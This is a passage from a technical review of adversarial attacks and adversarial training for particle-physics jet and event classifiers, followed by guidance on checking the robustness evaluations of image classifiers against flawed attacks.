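| RobustParT | NGM | 90.9% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 64.3% | 53.0% |
| ParticleNet | None | 95.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 51.2% |
| UParT v1 | R-NGM | 95.1% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| UParT v2 | Adversarial, type not named | 95.5% | 85.9% | 73.4% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

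RobustParT accepts fewer b jets than the older DeepJet at the loose and medium settings, by 2.7 and 1.1 points. It does better from the tight setting on, and leads by 4.5 points at 0.01%. The loss at the loose setting may not be a result of making the network more robust, since in De Moor's thesis RobustParT is ahead of DeepJet at all three settings covered, including the loose one. The order could differ because CMS combined charm and light jets, which De Moor counted separately, or because CMS simulated the detector as it was in 2024.

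The table doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because too much else changed with it. DeepJet uses convolutional and recurrent layers, ParticleNet is a graph network, and the others are transformers. Between the two versions of UParT, the number of parameters grew from 2 million to 5.7 million, the training set grew from 35 million to 70 million jets, and CMS switched to a different optimiser. CMS found that larger networks and larger training sets improve b-tagging on their own, which may be enough to explain why the second version does better.

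More fundamentally, every efficiency in the table comes from unaltered simulated jets. Adversarial training is meant to help when jets differ from the simulation, so the table would not show its benefit even if it worked perfectly. The useful comparison for UParT v1 is again De Moor's, between copies trained with and without R-NGM. The two copies did equally well on unaltered jets, and the R-NGM copy did better under attack.

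### Simulation errors do not follow the gradient

Stein objects to the whole approach because both nature and simulation programs produce jets independently of the network that will later classify them, and adds that real simulation errors are very unlikely to push every feature in the direction that harms the tagger most. Moreover, physicists ultimately want a tagger that behaves the same on simulated and recorded jets, rather than one that resists such a push.

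A sign attack greatly overstates the effect of independent errors. For a linear score with 184 equally weighted inputs, independent random errors of a fixed size shift the score by about a fourteenth as much as a sign step of that size. But simulation errors need not be independent. If part of the detector is slightly out of place, the impact parameters of many tracks may shift together, and by more than ε allows. An attack with small limits can miss that error altogether.

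Knowing the covariance of the jets would not fully solve the problem, because it describes how jets differ from one another, and the simulation may be wrong in quite different directions. A realistic attack would need an estimate of how the simulation's errors vary together, which physicists might get by comparing several simulation programs or descriptions of the detector. NGM and R-NGM deliberately use no such information. De Moor sets ε by how much the tagger can tolerate in training, not by the size of any known error.

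Some evidence suggests that training against the worst case may also help with ordinary errors. Stein reports that the adversarially trained tagger from 2022 also did better than the ordinary one when the team shifted the inputs systematically up or down, or added random noise. These changes did not use the network's gradient, but they were still artificial changes to simulated jets.

CMS's *Run 3 commissioning results of heavy-flavor jet tagging* (2024) gives a more direct test by comparing simulated jets with recorded ones from 2022 and 2023, before applying scale factors. In four of its five selections of collisions, simulation and data agreed slightly better for RobustParT than for DeepJet and ParticleNet. In the fifth, which is rich in charm jets, they agreed reasonably well for all three taggers. These are judgements from plots, and the taggers again differ in architecture as well as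 in training.

De Moor reports that the scale factors for RobustParT were not significantly better than those for ParticleNet, possibly because the added robustness is too small relative to the errors in the simulation. In early results for UParT, 2022 collision data and simulation agreed better for the copy trained with R-NGM than for the copy trained without attacks, mainly among jets with very low or very high b scores. Because the two copies share an architecture, this is the clearest evidence so far that training with the attack helps on real data, though De Moor calls it preliminary.

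Attacks of this kind cannot reproduce some simulation errors. If the simulation models jet formation incorrectly, a real jet may contain different kinds of particles from a simulated one, which no small shift in the simulated jet's features can reproduce. De Moor therefore expects calibration to remain necessary. If adversarial training fails to bring simulation and data closer together, the thesis suggests using recorded jets from selections dominated by one flavour, so that a network can learn the actual differences.

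Physicists can also use the gradient to find the inputs that need attention. *Where Does the Particle Transformer Look Inside a Jet?* (Qian, 2026) breaks down the network's response by particle and by feature, partly to diagnose the network's sensitivity to simulation errors. Multiplying one of these responses by the measured error in the same input would estimate how far that error moves the network's output, without assuming that the error is aligned with the gradient.

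## Attacks that pass the usual checks on the data

Physicists usually check simulated data against recorded data by comparing the histogram of each feature and the correlation between each pair of features. For 30 features, that means 30 histograms and 435 correlations. *Shapes are not enough* describes these as the routine checks in particle physics, along with a few two-dimensional plots and a comparison of the network's outputs in selected samples.

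A network can rely on patterns that neither the histograms nor the correlations show. Suppose three features can each be +1 or −1, and their product is +1 in every record of class A and −1 in every record of class B. If the four possible combinations in each class are equally common, then in both classes every histogram is evenly split and every pairwise correlation is zero. A network can still separate the classes perfectly. Flipping the sign of one feature in every record would then change all of that network's predictions while leaving the histograms and correlations the same.

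Ordinary attacks do not pass the checks so easily. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, Saala ran the iterated sign attack on a jet classifier at eight strengths and used a chi-squared test to compare the histograms before and after the attack. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, came out as zero every time.

Overlapping teams, mostly from Bonn and Aachen, have since published four attacks that are restricted in other ways. The term "correlation-aware" could describe at least two of them, although the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack destroys correlations and CONSERVAttack preserves them.

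### Measuring changes to a whole dataset

Two of the teams measure changes to a histogram with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let p and q be the shares of events in each bin before and after the attack, and let m be their average. The distance is

D_JS = √(½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m))

where D(p‖m) adds up p · ln(p/m) over all bins. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 0.83 for histograms that don't overlap at all. If a feature has half its events in each of two bins and the attack changes the split to 60–40, the distance is 0.07.

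Whether a given distance is noticeable depends on the number of events. Two independent samples of n events from the same source, sorted into K well-filled bins, typically differ by about √((K − 1)/(4n)). With 200 bins, that is 0.03 for 50,000 events and 0.007 for a million. A distance of 0.02 would therefore be lost in sampling noise with 50,000 events but noticeable with a million.

For correlations, *Shapes are not enough* uses the relative change in the correlation matrix C:

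Δ_F = ‖C_after − C_before‖ / ‖C_before‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the correlation between the bank's income and debt falls from 0.9 to 0.7, Δ_F is 0.15, and if it falls to zero, Δ_F is 0.67. With many features, Δ_F can be small even when the correlation between one pair changes a lot. For 30 weakly correlated features, a Δ_F of 0.2 could mean that all 435 correlations changed by about 0.04, or that only one changed, by nearly 0.8.

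### Redrawing features from their own histograms

Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, introduced the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack. It needs no gradient, only the network's predictions:

1. Build a fine histogram of each feature over a whole dataset.
2. For one input, choose at random which features to redraw.
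3. Replace each chosen feature with a random value from its own histogram, ignoring all the other features.
4. Ask the network for its prediction. Stop if the class has changed, and otherwise redraw, up to 100 times.

Of the bank's twenty past customers, nine were high in both income and debt, nine were low in both, and two were mixed. After both features are redrawn, each of the four combinations of high and low has five customers on average. Each histogram still has ten high and ten low values, but the correlation has fallen from 0.8 to zero.

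The attack weakens correlations less when it redraws fewer features. A pair of features keeps its relationship only in the inputs where the attack redraws neither. If the attack redraws 10 of 87 features, it leaves a given pair unchanged in 78% of inputs, so correlations shrink to roughly 78% of their former size. If it redraws 40, they shrink to roughly 29%.

The histograms do change a little, because the attack keeps only draws that alter the prediction. For a customer who repays, it keeps draws that resemble a defaulter, and these tend to have low incomes. The opposite happens for defaulters. The two shifts partly cancel in a histogram of all customers, but would show up in separate histograms for each class.

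The team tested the attack on six tasks. To study retraining, they cut the training data, in one case from 276,720 jets to 60,878. They then doubled the reduced set by adding attacked copies with their correct labels.

| Task | Features | Features open to redrawing | Network weights | Effect of retraining on clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons decaying invisibly | 8 | 8 | 210 | Mostly worse |
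| Top-quark or W-boson jets | 87 | 87 | 59,263 | Better |
| Rain in Australia | 21 | 9 | 1,421 | Mostly worse |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 560 | 111,514 | Better in some settings |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 561 | 548 | 82,902 | Better in some settings |
| Death in intensive care | 153 | 33 | 65,093 | Slightly better |

The last column describes ordinary performance when data are scarce. It doesn't show whether the retrained networks resist attacks.

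On the two particle physics tasks, the average Jensen–Shannon distance was about 0.01. LowProFool, an attack on tabular data that mostly avoids changing important features, typically produced distances two to ten times as large across the six tasks. Flek and colleagues define the fooling ratio as the share of correctly classified inputs that the network misclassifies after the attack. They plot this ratio without giving numerical values, but it rises on every task as more features are redrawn.

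High values are hard to interpret, partly because the attack gets so many attempts. If one random draw in twenty changes the prediction, at least one of 100 draws will change it 99.4% of the time. Also, once the attack has redrawn every feature, nothing of the original input remains, so the old label no longer applies and a changed prediction need not be a mistake.

### Weighing changes by measurement uncertainty

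Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, start from the error of the measuring instrument instead of the histograms. For each input, their attack searches for the change with the lowest cost:

cost = (1/N) · Σ ((x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ)² + β · (f − g)²

N is the number of features, σᵢ is the uncertainty of feature i, and f is the network's score for the class it originally predicted. The target g is usually 0 and the weight β is usually 1. A multiplier s scales all the uncertainties together, so a tester can find the value of s at which the prediction flips.

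If the network starts out fully confident, the quantity MiniFool minimizes equals 1 when the input is unchanged. With each feature's shift measured in units of its uncertainty, the best change therefore has an average squared shift of at most 1, which is also what ordinary random errors produce. In effect, MiniFool's change is about as large as measurement noise but in a harmful direction. Because the limit applies only to the average, one feature out of 600 could move by 24 uncertainties if the others did not change.

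The formula could account for correlated errors with a covariance matrix, as a covariance-shaped set does, but none of the published tests does this. MiniFool also doesn't compare histograms or correlations.

The team developed it for IceCube, a neutrino observatory with light sensors in about a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. In 2024, IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, where it expected about 0.5 background events. One of the networks behind this result uses images of the light signals to distinguish tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos. The team assumed an uncertainty of 10% for each pixel that had recorded light.

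At that uncertainty, one of the seven candidates flipped. The other six flipped only at about ten times that uncertainty, which the experiment rules out. Simulated electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically flipped at or below the nominal uncertainty, while correctly identified tau neutrinos flipped only far above it. One fragile candidate out of seven is therefore consistent with the expected background. The results were similar for handwritten digits, where the network labelled about 80% of misclassified images correctly after the attack. A flipped prediction can be a sign that the original prediction was wrong.

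The third test used DeepJet, the CMS tagger, which has more than 600 inputs. Its AUC for b jets fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at s = 0.0003, and to 0.752 at s = 1. The team did not know the uncertainties of all the inputs, so it gave them a common scale, and these values of s therefore have no physical meaning. Flek and colleagues report no overall fooling ratio for MiniFool and did not retrain any network on its results. The search can take a few seconds per input, so using it to build large training sets is impractical.

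### Preserving both histograms and correlations

CONSERVAttack, which *Shapes are not enough* introduced in March 2026, uses the gradient's sign only to propose changes:

1. For each feature of an event, find the direction that raises the loss.
2. List candidate values in that direction, at fixed intervals.
3. For each candidate, calculate how the histogram and the correlation matrix of the whole dataset would change.
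4. Choose the candidate with the lowest α · D_JS + β · Δ_F, or leave the feature alone if every candidate exceeds a preset limit.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, skipping events whose prediction has already changed.

The weights for the Higgs task were α = 4 and β = 1, so the attack selects the candidate that disturbs the dataset least, even if another would harm the prediction more.

The team tested it on two fully connected networks. One separates simulated Higgs events from background using 30 features, and the other separates top-quark from W-boson jets using 87 features. The figures are averages over ten networks, except where the table gives a limit.

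| Task | Fooling ratio | Jensen–Shannon distance | Δ_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 0.89 | Below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | Below 0.2 |
| Jets | 0.675 | 0.045 | 0.182 |

These ratios count every event whose predicted class changes. They show that predictions can change greatly even when the usual statistics change only slightly. Individual events may still have changed a lot, because the attack doesn't limit how much each event can change.

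Suppose an attacker swaps all the features of a customer who repaid with those of a customer who defaulted in the bank's records. The dataset still contains exactly the same records, so every statistic of the features is unchanged, yet both predictions flip. The only error is that the labels no longer match the records. Under a rule that protects only the combined dataset, such swaps can produce a fooling ratio near 1, even for a perfect classifier.

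Many of the events altered by CONSERVAttack pass the usual checks but can be recognised by a second network that uses all the features together. This detector was trained to separate clean from attacked events, and discarding the events it flagged reduced the fooling ratio on the Higgs task to between 0.05 and 0.08.

Thirteen of the 30 Higgs features are quantities that physicists derive from the other 17 by exact formulas, such as the ratio of two particles' momenta. The attack changes features one at a time and doesn't recalculate the derived ones. Recomputing them from the other features and comparing the results with the recorded values could therefore expose many attacked events without a neural network.

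Retraining also reduced the fooling ratio. The team repeatedly attacked the training events, added the results to the training set and trained again. They tested each network on attacks computed mostly on other networks with the same design. On the Higgs task, the ratio fell from about 0.70 to 0.20 on average over the retraining rounds, and to 0.15 using the best round for each network. They computed no new attack on the retrained networks, so the improvement is evidence only about old attacks. They write that robustness against attacks with full access is very hard to achieve.

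In a separate experiment with 5,000 Higgs training events instead of about 150,000, adding attacked events raised the AUC on clean data by about one percentage point.

### Replacing linear correlation with distance correlation

*Shapes are not enough* includes a toy dataset showing that linear correlation can miss dependence between features. Signal events form a round cloud at the centre of a plane, and background events form a ring around it. In the ring, the horizontal and vertical positions have zero correlation but still depend on each other, because an event at the far right must be near the middle vertically.

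CONSERVAttack moved many background events into the centre and changed 35.4% of predictions. The histograms of the background events changed noticeably, though they kept their central dip. The team attributes the changes in the histograms to the attack having only two features to alter. Another likely reason is that the team attacked only background events, so no signal events moved the other way to compensate. Many of the moved events also landed where signal events are common, so it was reasonable to classify them as signal.

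To preserve nonlinear relationships as well, the team replaced ordinary correlation with distance correlation on the Higgs task. This measure compares the distances between events in one feature with the distances between the same events in another, and it is zero only if the two features are independent. For 30 features and 1,000 events, checking one candidate with distance correlation takes on the order of 900 million operations, compared with about 30 for ordinary correlation, which the attack can update without recomputing it from scratch.

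The team therefore used only 2,500 attacked events to train the detector and 1,000 to test it, and repeated the attack with ordinary correlation on equally small samples. The attack with distance correlation had a substantially lower fooling ratio. The detector recognised the two kinds of attacked event about equally well.

The lower ratio is consistent with a stricter constraint leaving less room for attacks, but other settings also differed. On the test events, a single move of the attack with distance correlation could change the histogram measure by at most 0.01 and the correlation measure by at most 0.00015. With ordinary correlation, the limits were 0.02 and 0.002.

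Distance correlation still measures dependence between only two features at a time. In the example with the product of three features, every pair is independent before and after the reversal, so all the distance correlations stay at zero while every prediction changes. An attack can preserve every pairwise relationship, linear or not, and still change how three or more features depend on one another.

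### Adding limits for each event

In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (May 2026), Flek, Jungs and colleagues limited the changes to each event and also protected the histograms. They criticised unrestricted attacks for using changes that no realistic error would produce, and they criticised MiniFool for allowing a feature to shift in the same direction across the whole sample.

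Their attack is an iterated sign attack that maximises the loss minus two penalties, one for changes to the histograms and one for the average of z², where z is the change to a feature divided by the feature's uncertainty. In the first two tasks, the uncertainty is 2% of the value for a momentum, 0.1% for an angle and 0.5% for an impact parameter. No feature can move by more than three uncertainties, and the steps shrink as z grows, to 14% of full length at z = 2 and 1% at z = 3.

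The histogram penalty discourages one-sided shifts. The team describes the z² penalty as a guard against them, but the average of z² is the same whether every event moves up by one uncertainty or half move up and half move down. No penalty protects the correlations. The team relies on the changes being small to preserve them, and found no significant difference in the correlation matrices afterwards.

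The tests used three networks and data from simulated proton collisions. The first network separates pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons, using 12 features. The second separates quark jets from gluon jets. The third estimates whether the particles that escaped detection carried away more than a set amount of energy.

| Task | Network | Weights | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
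|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks or W bosons | Fully connected | 7,000 | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Quark or gluon jets | Graph network | 100,000 | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| Missing energy | Transformer | 400,000 | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.666 |

The fooling ratio was 2% to 3% on all three tasks, and most of the events whose classification flipped were already close to the decision threshold. The team also trained networks to distinguish clean from attacked events. These did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.495 on the first task, although the same kind of detector had detected most of the changes made by CONSERVAttack.

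Retraining on both clean and attacked events removed most of the difference. But as with CONSERVAttack, the team generated the attacked events only once, from the original network. In two of the three tasks, the retrained network did slightly better on attacked events than on clean ones. This could be label leaking, but the differences are about the size of their statistical uncertainties.

The team compares the networks with simple selection rules, such as requiring more than two jets above certain momenta. On the first task, the rule accepted 39.4% of top-quark events both before and after the attack. But the attack targeted the network, so this is weak evidence of how the rule would fare against an attack designed for it. The network also remained far more useful at the same level of background rejection, accepting 60.0% of top-quark events before the attack and 58.0% after it.

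### Why the fooling ratios differ so much

The Higgs result of 0.89 is about 30 to 45 times the May 2026 attack's 2% to 3%. The table compares the restrictions on all four attacks.

| Attack | Limit for each event | Histograms | Pairwise correlations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Distribution Shuffle | Values must occur in the feature's histogram | Nearly kept | Weakened or destroyed | Ratio rises with features redrawn |
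| MiniFool | Cost grows with change relative to uncertainty | Not checked | Not checked | 1 of 7 neutrino candidates flipped |
| CONSERVAttack | None | Nearly kept | Nearly kept | 0.89 (Higgs), 0.675 (jets) |
| May 2026 attack | Three uncertainties per feature | Nearly kept | Nearly kept, without a penalty | 2% to 3% |

The limit on changes to each event probably explains most of the gap. Under the May 2026 rules, a jet momentum of 100 units can change only to a value between 94 and 106. CONSERVAttack can change it much more, as long as changes to other events compensate in the histogram.

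A ratio of 2% is also about what one would expect for small limits, because any classifier with a threshold has some cases close to it. In the bank example with a single Gaussian, where income and debt have a correlation of 0.9, changes within a box of ε = 0.01 can reverse the prediction for every customer whose score is within 0.03 of zero, which is 2.0% of customers.

The two figures come from different tasks and networks, and neither team ran both attacks on the same network. Dataset size matters too, because changing one event in a large dataset hardly affects the overall statistics, so CONSERVAttack can alter events more freely. With the smaller samples in the distance-correlation study, its fooling ratio was much lower even with ordinary correlation. The ratio therefore depends on the network, the dataset and the settings.

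The studies also define an attack's success rate differently. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 events correctly, and an attack changes its prediction for 300 of those and 100 of the other 200. CONSERVAttack and the May 2026 study divide all 400 changed predictions by the 1,000 events, which gives 40%. The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack counts only the 800 events that the network classified correctly before the attack, which gives 37.5%.

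### Real uncertainty or worst case

*Shapes are not enough* proposes using the fooling ratio to estimate an upper bound on the errors that unknown flaws in the simulation could cause in a network. If the ratio is no larger than the known uncertainties after the detector has removed attacked events, physicists would not need to add another uncertainty. Otherwise they would look for an overlooked cause and, if they found none, consider adding an uncertainty.

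The fooling ratio isn't a strict upper bound, however, because a better search might raise it and the simulation may contain errors that the constraints exclude. It also doesn't measure the error in a physics result. If 15 of 1,000 events move into the selected group and 15 move out, the fooling ratio is 3% but the number of selected events stays the same.

A flaw that changed 89% of predictions would often be obvious from the network's outputs, which CONSERVAttack doesn't constrain. Physicists examine samples that consist mainly of known background. Suppose a perfect classifier receives 950 background and 50 signal events. If its predictions flip for 89% of each group, the number of events labelled as signal jumps from 50 to about 851. In a sample with 500 events of each kind, the same flaw would leave that number unchanged at 500.

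The flaw could be confined to events that physicists cannot check in this way. To test this, CONSERVAttack divided the Higgs data by a reconstructed mass, preserved histograms and correlations only in the part dominated by background, and allowed large, unrestricted changes elsewhere. The attack changed nearly 80% of predictions overall and nearly 100% of those in the unrestricted part. Agreement in one region therefore guarantees nothing about another, although unrestricted changes would defeat almost any classifier.

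The May 2026 study by Flek and colleagues makes the more modest claim that the loss of performance is a range within an assumed set of uncertainties, not an error that must actually exist. For the top-quark task, the drop from 60.0% to 58.0% corresponds to a scale factor of 0.967. Stein's objection applies here too, since a real simulation error is unlikely to match the network's weaknesses. The study doesn't test random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the loss depends on targeting those weaknesses.

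CONSERVAttack's changed events still fooled the Higgs network about 70% of the time when most of them were computed on a different copy of it, so the harmful directions are not specific to one set of weights. They may reflect features of the task that every network learns. This is some reason for concern, because a simulation error could affect those features without anyone computing a gradient.

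The most direct evidence on whether such events occur is a test of the CONSERVAttack detector on CMS collisions recorded in 2012. The detector was trained only on simulated events, yet it accepted recorded jets as clean almost as often as simulated ones, about 80% of the time even at strict thresholds. Recorded data therefore don't appear to be full of events that resemble the attack's output. However, the detector was trained to recognise the traces of one attack, and a real flaw in the simulation could leave different traces.

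## Checking and reporting a robustness figure

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true figure, so a reported 60% may be close to the truth or far too high. A few more attack runs can often show which, and published defences have repeatedly failed once someone did these extra runs.

### Defences that failed on re-examination

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been reported, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

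| Defence | Data | Published accuracy under attack | After re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and their published figures held up.

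Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nearly all of the papers proposing these defences had included an adaptive attack, but it was often one that had beaten an older defence and had not been adjusted to the new one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

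### Many steps against one

A network's accuracy under an iterated attack should be no higher than under a one-step attack with the same budget. If it is higher, the cause is probably a stuck search, a wrong step size or an error in the code. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps. If accuracy drops further, the search hadn't finished. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, gradient attacks with steps of 1/255 generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million.

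Sometimes a defense's designers run only a one-step attack, so there is no multi-step result to compare it with. This happened with stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen units each time the network runs, so a single gradient reflects a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

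### Larger budgets

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. Once each pixel can take any value, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, and accuracy should be zero.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found violations of both rules in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images with Auto-PGD, using either the cross-entropy loss or the difference between the two class scores.

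| Network and training data | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear and marginal marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, clear and marginal marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
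| VGG-16, clear and marginal marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, clear and marginal marks | Score difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

This happened because cross-entropy gradients were rounded to zero, for example when the two scores for a mark were 49.2 and −48.6. A failed check shows that the search is faulty but not how large the error is. When the team changed the loss at 4/255, the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks stayed at 100% accuracy, while the one trained on both kinds of mark dropped from 16.8% to 0%.

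In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran attacks that could change an image by any amount against six published image classifiers, five of them from RobustBench. The attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images tried, depending on the network. They consider the networks' robustness figures unreliable, but this test can't show how far accuracy at 8/255 would fall under a better attack.

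On tabular data, accuracy may stay above zero if some features are frozen or records must obey exact rules, because even an unlimited budget may not turn a record into one of another class. Accuracy should still never rise as the budget grows.

### Random search and attacks from other networks

Random sampling within the allowed set should not find harmful changes that a gradient attack missed. If it does, the gradient is misleading the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random changes per input, and a few hundred thousand for a sample of about a hundred inputs. The results have to be compared input by input, because an average can hide cases where only random sampling succeeded.

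Passing this check is weak evidence of robustness. If one allowed change in a billion is harmful, a million random samples have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, is a more demanding check. For example, it beat the gradient attacks on Xiao's CIFAR-10 network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input make the output jump.

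Changes computed on another network should not do more damage than changes computed on the network under test, since an attacker with full access can use both. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a source network as similar as possible to the one under test, with the same training data, and looking for changes that make the source network misclassify inputs with high confidence.

The results in the paper on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, fail a check of this kind. The paper's gradient attack on the network left 80% accuracy, but changes computed on another network left only 67%. The encoding jumps from one value to the next, so it has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the network but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower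 than that of a network adversarially trained without the encoding.

*Keep It Real* (2025) found the same pattern in a newer defence that compresses images before classifying them. One of the compression models, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that followed the gradient through the defence, but its accuracy fell sharply under black-box attacks and attacks that used approximate gradients.

### The loss along the attack's path

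During an iterated attack, the loss should mostly rise and then level off. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. If it never changes, the gradient may be zero, and if it swings up and down, the steps may be too large or the gradient too noisy. Pintor and colleagues track the highest loss reached so far and treat an attack as unfinished if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement.

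The iterated attack in four widely used software libraries had a simple programming error. It returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had fooled the network and the last one did not. A tester should keep the best point found during the search.

A smooth loss curve doesn't show that a network is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested two small networks on images of clothing, one trained on iterated attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the other with a budget of 0.2. Their loss curves were similar, but under attacks with a budget of 0.2, the first network's accuracy was 8.4% and the second's was 68.2%. The curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%), so the result is mainly a warning against using a curve at one budget to predict accuracy at another.

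### Seven repaired evaluations

Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into automatic flags. They first test ten inputs for zero or erratic gradients, which would make a full run pointless. They then attack every input and look for successful changes that the attack found but discarded, searches that stopped too early, and changes that fool a substitute network but not the real one. If the attack still fails, they try it without a limit on the size of the change. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images before and after they repaired the attacks.

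| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradient rounded to zero |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 67% | 9% | Noisy gradient, discarded successes |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Random gradient, unfinished search |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Only ten steps |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 1% | Unfinished search, tiny gradient |
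| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Attack ignored the compression |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Search stuck in the "reject" class |

No flags appeared for two networks with sound evaluations. Most of the flawed evaluations were already well known to be flawed, so these results are good evidence that the flags catch familiar mistakes, but weaker evidence that they catch new ones. Pintor and colleagues stress that a better attack may still succeed when no flag appears.

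Standard attacks need the same checks. Auto-PGD with the score-ratio loss left the "weakness into a strength" defence with 68% accuracy. This was because the defence rejects suspicious inputs and the attack didn't avoid rejection.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength, so the attack's name alone does not identify the test. *Evaluating the Evaluators* compared versions of Auto-PGD from different libraries on CIFAR-10. One version scored 90.9% and another 26%, on a scale where 100% means matching the best result from all attacks combined. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Before relying on an implementation, a tester can run it on a network that others have already shown to be weak.

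*AttackBench* (2024), the fuller account of the same benchmark, adapts attacks that need a fixed budget by searching for the smallest budget at which they succeed on each input. Each search has ten stages and uses 2,000 queries in total. Sorting the inputs by that budget gives the accuracy at every budget.

Results at these smallest budgets also help address a newer criticism. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy at 4/255 doesn't show how easily the other 10% of inputs can be attacked. Some may fail at a far smaller budget, which is more severe under the paper's audit. *Auto-ART* (2026) likewise objects to using average robustness as a stand-in for the worst case, or treating resistance to a fixed set of attacks as proof of safety.

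*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that many researchers now use AutoAttack to meet the 2019 recommendations. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence can satisfy every item on their checklist.

### One step or many, box or covariance-shaped set

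A robustness figure can mislead because the attack is weak or because the set of allowed perturbations is unsuitable. Running four attacks separates these two errors: one-step and many-step attacks in the box, and one-step and many-step attacks along Σg in a covariance-shaped set. The two many-step attacks should use the same number of steps and restarts.

The curved loss used earlier, 0.1a + 0.05b − ab, illustrates this. Suppose both features have a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and both budgets are 1.

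| Change in the loss | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.85 | 1.05 |
| Covariance-shaped set | −0.80 | 0.07 |

The columns differ because the one-step search misses harmful changes in both sets and lowers the loss instead. In the "many steps" column, the rows differ because the covariance-shaped set excludes the worst change in the box, which moves the two features in opposite directions. A tester who compared the sets using only one step would get −0.85 and −0.80 and might conclude that the choice of set hardly matters.

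For a real network, the cells would contain accuracies. If accuracy in the box is 70% after one step and 40% after many, the one-step figure was at least 30 points too high. An accuracy of 65% under the iterated attack in the covariance-shaped set wouldn't contradict the 40%, because the two figures describe different threats. The tester has to decide which changes the system will face. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not carry over well from one kind of allowed change to another, so training can widen the gap between the two sets.

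### Matching the budgets

Because the two sets measure a change differently, the size of the gap between them depends on how the tester matches the budgets. For the same curved loss and a box with ε = 1, four possible rules give very different answers:

| What the two sets have in common | Mahalanobis budget | Largest rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change to one feature | 1.00 | 0.07 |
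| Share of known harmless changes inside the set | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Volume | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| Euclidean length of the worst change | 4.46 | 1.05 |

With the first rule, the covariance-shaped set lies inside the box, so its true robust accuracy can't be lower than the box's, and only the size of the gap is informative. If an attack finds an error in the covariance-shaped set for an input where the search of the box found none, the search of the box was too weak.

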